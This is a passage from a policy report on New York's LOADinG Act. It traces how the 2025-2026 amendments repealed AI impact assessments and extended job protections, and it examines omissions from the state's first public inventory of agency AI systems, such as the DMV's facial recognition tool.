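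DiNapoli could already audit state agencies, as he had just shown, but a law could add a fixed schedule so that audits would not depend on each Comptroller's priorities. Auditors also need something to audit against, and the impact assessments would have given them test results to check. Independent audits would therefore have worked better alongside the repealed rules than as a replacement for them.

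### The February 2026 amendment

On January 5, 2026, Gonzalez sent the Senate leadership a report that cited the audit in support of impact assessments. Three days later, she introduced a bill to repeal them. The bill was another chapter amendment, and her memorandum, quoted by the Manhattan Institute, called it "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter". It became law on February 13, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* (2026).

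The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) removed the assessments, the remaining human review rules, the annual lists of automated tools and the second inventory. It kept the original inventory of state AI systems. Local governments and public universities must now list only the tools they use for employment decisions, and only "to the extent feasible".

The memorandum's phrase describes how the change came about but not why. The tax officials' objection may have played a part, because the extension act had brought back the 30-day wait without an exception for fraud. The act also had drafting problems. It took effect on December 19, 2025, and required ITS to publish the second inventory on December 30, using information that agencies were supposed to have submitted 60 days earlier. But legislators could have corrected the dates without abandoning the assessments.

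Agencies still have their duties under the ITS policy, so they are back to the arrangement the auditors criticised, plus an inventory and any improvements ITS has made to the policy.

### The dispute over the job protections

The assessments were added and later dropped, but the February 2026 amendment extended the job protections to employees of counties, cities, towns and villages. The Manhattan Institute argues that a law about accountable AI now mainly stops governments from automating work, and that public services will be slower and more expensive as a result.

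The unions have been open about their interest in jobs. After Hochul signed the original Act, the Public Employees Federation (2024) called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". The Institute treats statements like this as proof of the law's real purpose, but the unions also campaigned for the rules that legislators repealed. Lyons told Williams that the original bill was primarily a transparency measure. Urging Hochul to sign the extension, Lyons (2025) wrote that periodic reviews of AI were as important as monitoring its adoption. New York State United Teachers (2025) argued that people should make any decision that could have "life altering consequences" for the public.

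Gonzalez and Cilento also warned that failures can go unnoticed for years if an agency replaces its experts. An agency that has let its caseworkers go will struggle to find anyone who can tell when the software is wrong. But the job protections do not require the remaining staff to check the software or the agency to train them for it, which were the gaps the auditors found.

The Institute's history of the law is mostly accurate. The statutes confirm that legislators enacted and repealed the assessments twice, and that an agency may not transfer an employee's existing duties to an AI system even if nobody loses a job or any pay. The history makes a small mistake in its table, which dates the protection of community college staff two months too late. They gained it under the December 2025 act. The history also misses a drafting error in that act. The sections on school districts prohibited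 the transfer of duties performed by employees "of the state", which left it unclear whether teachers' duties were covered until the February 2026 amendment corrected the wording.

The Institute's larger claim, that the law stops AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now do, is overstated. The protections apply only to AI systems that may directly affect the public, and they exclude basic automation. They also cover only existing duties, so an agency can probably give an AI system work that nobody was doing before. The Institute concedes that a narrow reading might exclude an assistant that helps an employee draft documents. Some of its best evidence for AI's benefits comes from such assistants, including a trial in which British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. Its argument is stronger for tasks like sorting and processing applications, where much of the saving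 comes from handing the work to AI.

The Institute expects cautious managers to read the LOADinG Act broadly because terms such as "displacement" have no definition. That seems plausible, but the Institute found no reported dispute under the Act. Its nearest example is a September 2025 complaint in which a union accused the Nassau County district attorney's office of using automated systems for data entry that union members used to do. The union relied on its contract and collective bargaining law because the Act did not yet cover county employees. The Institute suggests that a similar complaint could now use the Act as well. This would depend on the software, because a program that only copies case details between systems might count as basic automation.

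The Institute also uses DiNapoli's audit to argue that the state has been slow to carry out the accountability rules that survived. The audit cannot show this, because the auditors examined the ITS policy and reported three months before the surviving rules took effect in July 2025.

The job protections may also not last as long as the Institute's account suggests. Those for state employees expire on July 1, 2028, along with the December 2025 act, while the AI inventory has no expiry date. The Institute lists the expiry dates in a table but does not discuss them. The unions will presumably ask for an extension, and legislators could then reconsider whether to require agencies to test their systems.

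## What the state's first AI inventory shows

The AI inventory requirement is the main accountability rule left in the LOADinG Act after its amendments. ITS published the first inventory on December 30, 2025. According to Zou, it listed 19 systems from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies and omitted several well-known systems.

### How a system gets onto the list

The February 2025 amendment created the inventory in section 103-e of the State Technology Law (New York State Senate, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*). The inventory covers AI systems, defined much as in the ITS policy, that "directly impact the public". This means that their use would control, materially affect or meaningfully influence activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The law's examples include assessing individuals in law enforcement, making decisions about benefits or child welfare, and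 running emergency services.

The law does not specify who decides whether a system meets these conditions. In the original AI Policy, the New York State Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) left the question of public impact to each agency, "in consultation with ITS". Because agencies report their own systems, in practice they make the first decision. If an agency wrongly excludes a system, it may never send ITS anything to correct.

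ITS posts the inventory on the state's open data website every December 30, and agencies must submit their entries at least 60 days earlier, by October 31. ITS may withhold information if publishing it would endanger the security of the state's technology, or if the state's Freedom of Information Law permits. That law has exemptions for matters such as personal privacy and police investigations. Agencies can ask ITS to leave a tool out, but ITS decides. ITS also sends a copy of the inventory to the governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. The inventory law does not specify whether their copy includes what the public version leaves out.

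Each entry in NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) lists the agency, vendor, product, and main AI capability, and describes the system's purpose and use. The dataset's description does not mention risk assessments or accuracy tests, so the public cannot learn from the inventory whether anyone has checked that a system works.

Even so, Zou used the vendors' names to link three of the listed products to legal disputes. Eightfold, a hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match people with jobs, faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening. A class action alleging voice theft involves the AI narration in the Higher Education Services Corporation's instructional materials. Software that the Office for People With Developmental Disabilities uses to detect distracted driving was the subject of a $4.25 million privacy settlement in 2025.

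### The law and the policy impose different duties

The inventory duties in the law and the AI Policy overlap, but the law is considerably stricter about dates and gives ITS more power.

| | AI Policy, as issued in January 2024 | Section 103-e, in effect since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule | ITS, at any time | The legislature and governor |
| Whose systems it covers | State entities, plus outsiders such as contractors and local governments when they use technology the state administers | State agencies |
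| When agencies report | Within 180 days of receiving instructions from ITS | At least 60 days before publication |
| When ITS publishes | No date, and only "to the extent practicable" | Every December 30 |
| ITS's power to demand information | Agencies submit what the instructions call for | Agencies must provide any information ITS needs for the inventory |

Progress was slow under the policy alone. At a July 2024 meeting, the Public Employees Federation asked ITS what had happened to the inventory, which the union thought was due within 180 days. ITS replied that it would devise a form for collecting the information, according to the union's minutes (PEF, 2024).

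Agencies began reporting in March 2025. By then Hochul had signed the amendment and ITS knew what the auditors had found, so it is unclear which prompted the reporting. The dataset first appeared on NY Open Data on September 17, about when a 180-day deadline would have expired, and was updated on December 30, the first deadline under the law. ITS seems to have used one list to meet both requirements.

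The last row of the table matters most for the accuracy of the list. ITS officials had told the auditors that agencies were responsible for their own reporting. Since July 2025, ITS has had a legal right to ask an agency about a system it suspects is missing, and the agency must answer. But section 103-e does not require ITS to check anything and sets no penalty for an agency that omits a system. ITS published the first list with a disclaimer that it had not "independently validated" the entries.

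The New York State Senate's website still displayed the section on the second inventory, *Automated decision-making tool inventory*, in a version dated February 27, 2026, with a note that it expires in July 2028. The note is misleading because the February 2026 amendment, as printed by the Senate, had already repealed the section.

### The DMV's missing facial recognition software

The DMV listed two tools, one that verifies documents and one that translates forms. It did not list its facial recognition software.

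The software seems to meet both of the law's conditions. It uses computer vision, which the legal definition covers, and it picks out people whom staff may then investigate for fraud. DiNapoli wrote in his opinion article that the system met the state's definition of AI. Government Technology reported that the DMV had "exempted" the software although ITS had determined otherwise, so the state's technology office had apparently rejected the DMV's view before the first inventory came out.

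The DMV probably never submitted the software, or ITS conceded that it did not qualify. ITS could also have lawfully withheld the entry, perhaps at the DMV's request, but this seems less likely. The DMV's use of the software has been public knowledge for years and has led to thousands of arrests. The law also allows ITS to withhold "certain information", which fits the technical details of a fraud tool better than its existence.

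The DMV had agreed after the audit to review the software with ITS, but it did not respond to Zou's questions, so the outcome of the review is unclear. The public list is incomplete, but whether the DMV broke the law depends on what it sent to ITS, which neither agency has disclosed.

The Office for the Aging had also told the auditors that the AI Policy did not apply to its ElliQ companion robots, but the inventory does include them.

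### Police, counties and contractors

The other gaps that Zou found are harder to judge, because the agencies may have had legitimate reasons for them.

State contract records show that the State Police and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services use Dataminr, an AI system that monitors for threats and has drawn criticism for surveilling protesters. The inventory includes Homeland Security's use of it but has no entries for the State Police. Neither the State Police nor ITS would say whether the police had submitted anything.

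A State Police spokesperson said that the force used Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations". This distinction could be legitimate, because the law's coverage depends on how an agency uses a system, and two agencies can use the same product differently. But an alert that sends officers to a protest could meaningfully influence what happens there. ITS might also have withheld the entry to protect police work, although it is hard to see why the State Police's use would be more sensitive than Homeland Security's. The gap is suspicious, but an omission can't be proven without the submissions.

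The list also left out AI chatbots at at least seven county social services departments, which use them to handle extra calls after changes in eligibility for food assistance and other benefits. Onondaga County confirmed it had not taken part in the first round, though it had told the state's benefits agency about its chatbot and planned to report it in the next. The other six counties Zou contacted did not respond.

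These chatbots deal with the public, but section 103-e probably does not cover them because a county is not a state agency. Zou writes that the reporting duty extends to some local governments that work closely with state agencies, including county social services departments. The 2024 policy covered local governments only when they used or accessed technology that a state body administered. A county that bought its own chatbot and runs it on its own systems may have had no duty to report it, so Onondaga's plan to report could be voluntary.

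The Office of Children and Family Services is also missing from the inventory, although it has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. ITS said in an accompanying note that it excluded "back-office or purely internal AI tools". Training software might fall into that category, but software that steers how a caseworker handles a family would not. The office did not comment on which kind the subcontractor uses.

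The clearest case of a tool outside the rule is the AI licence plate reader, which the Division of Criminal Justice Services pays for through a grant programme for local police technology. Hochul announced $75 million in new funding for the programme in July 2026. The division's spokesman said ITS had determined that the division itself "did not employ any technology products" that met the definition of AI. He added that the division does not track or evaluate the AI that grant recipients use. The exemption is open to dispute, because data from the police devices flows into intelligence hubs that the division maintains. But even a complete inventory of state agencies' systems could omit much of the AI that the state pays for.

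### Why the list is so short

In *Testimony of Dru Rai*, his prepared statement for a February 2026 budget hearing, ITS director Dru Rai presented the "first-ever inventory" as evidence of the state's commitment to transparency (Rai, 2026). At the hearing, he conceded that the inventory's total of 19 systems seemed low. He guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be" because of submissions withheld for safety or privacy, but he was not sure.

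It is strange that the director of ITS has to guess this, because the law makes ITS responsible for deciding what to withhold, so it should have a record of every entry it left out. ITS could publish the number of withheld systems without identifying any of them, so that the public would know whether withheld entries explain the gaps.

Clara Langevin, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, blamed the reporting rule instead. She told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about tools that staff use internally to rank permit applications, flag cases for investigation or triage child welfare reports. The public never sees a triage system, but it can determine whose case gets attention first. An agency that reads only the note about internal tools might leave such a system out, even though the law expressly covers systems that meaningfully influence decisions about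 child welfare. Meanwhile, the Department of State listed Google Translate, which it uses to translate forms.

Scott Reif, a spokesman for ITS, defended the state's "extraordinary record" on safe and transparent AI. He said ITS had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reporting, but did not describe either. He also would not say how many agencies had submitted systems or which ones had to take part. Some of the roughly 87 agencies missing from the inventory may have no AI that affects the public, but ITS has not distinguished those that reported no systems from those that never replied or those whose entries it withheld. New York City names the agencies that report no tools, though DiNapoli's follow-up found that the city's inventory was also incomplete (City & State, 2026).

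Senator Gonzalez blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules and objected that the state can redact the public inventory. That power came with the February 2025 amendment, which Gonzalez sponsored on terms negotiated with the governor. Zou mistakenly traces it to the Act that Hochul signed in late 2024.

Other governments have had similar trouble. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programmes. Gonzalez and Langevin both consider the federal inventory more successful. Federal agencies must determine whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and systems with higher-impact uses go through several stages of review. New York could adopt a similar staged review without changing its law, because ITS already has the power to ask agencies for the information.

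### How ITS revised the AI Policy

ITS has revised the AI Policy at least twice since the auditors examined it, first in March 2025, in response to their findings, and again in June 2026.

The June revision removed a provision under which certain agencies, including the Labor Department, would have carried out risk assessments with ITS. Agencies now do them largely on their own. The original 2024 policy had no such provision, so ITS must have added it later, probably in March 2025. If so, ITS responded to the audit by taking a direct part in some assessments, then withdrew about 15 months later. ITS did not respond when Zou asked about the changes.

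Rai had described this division of labour at the February hearing. When Gonzalez asked how ITS was managing the risks of systems like Eightfold, Rai replied that ITS could offer help but the agencies were "responsible for taking the risk". The Labor Department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment of Eightfold, but did not say whether it had taken further precautions or received any direction from ITS because of the lawsuit.

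There is a reasonable case for making each agency responsible for its own systems, since it chooses them and knows what they are for. But it would have made more sense to finish training staff before ending the joint assessments. The auditors had found that agencies did not train staff to recognise inaccuracy or bias, both of which a risk assessment ought to catch. In a pilot, ITS has since offered nearly 1,000 state workers an AI course and a tool it had certified. Rai said ITS was exploring how to extend the training to more of the workforce.

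The June revision also narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies", the term used in section 103-e. ITS has not clarified whether "state agencies" includes bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subways and buses. The authority may not have had to report before the revision either, because the 2024 policy only encouraged public authorities to follow it.

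### The second round

Agencies had until October 31, 2026 to submit entries for the second inventory, which ITS must publish on December 30. No results were public as of early December. Local governments and public universities must publish their first lists of automated employment tools by December 30, where feasible.

Listing the DMV's facial recognition software in the next inventory, and disclosing how many systems ITS withheld, would be better signs of progress than a higher number of entries. Agencies may have bought more AI since the first round, so the number is a poor measure.
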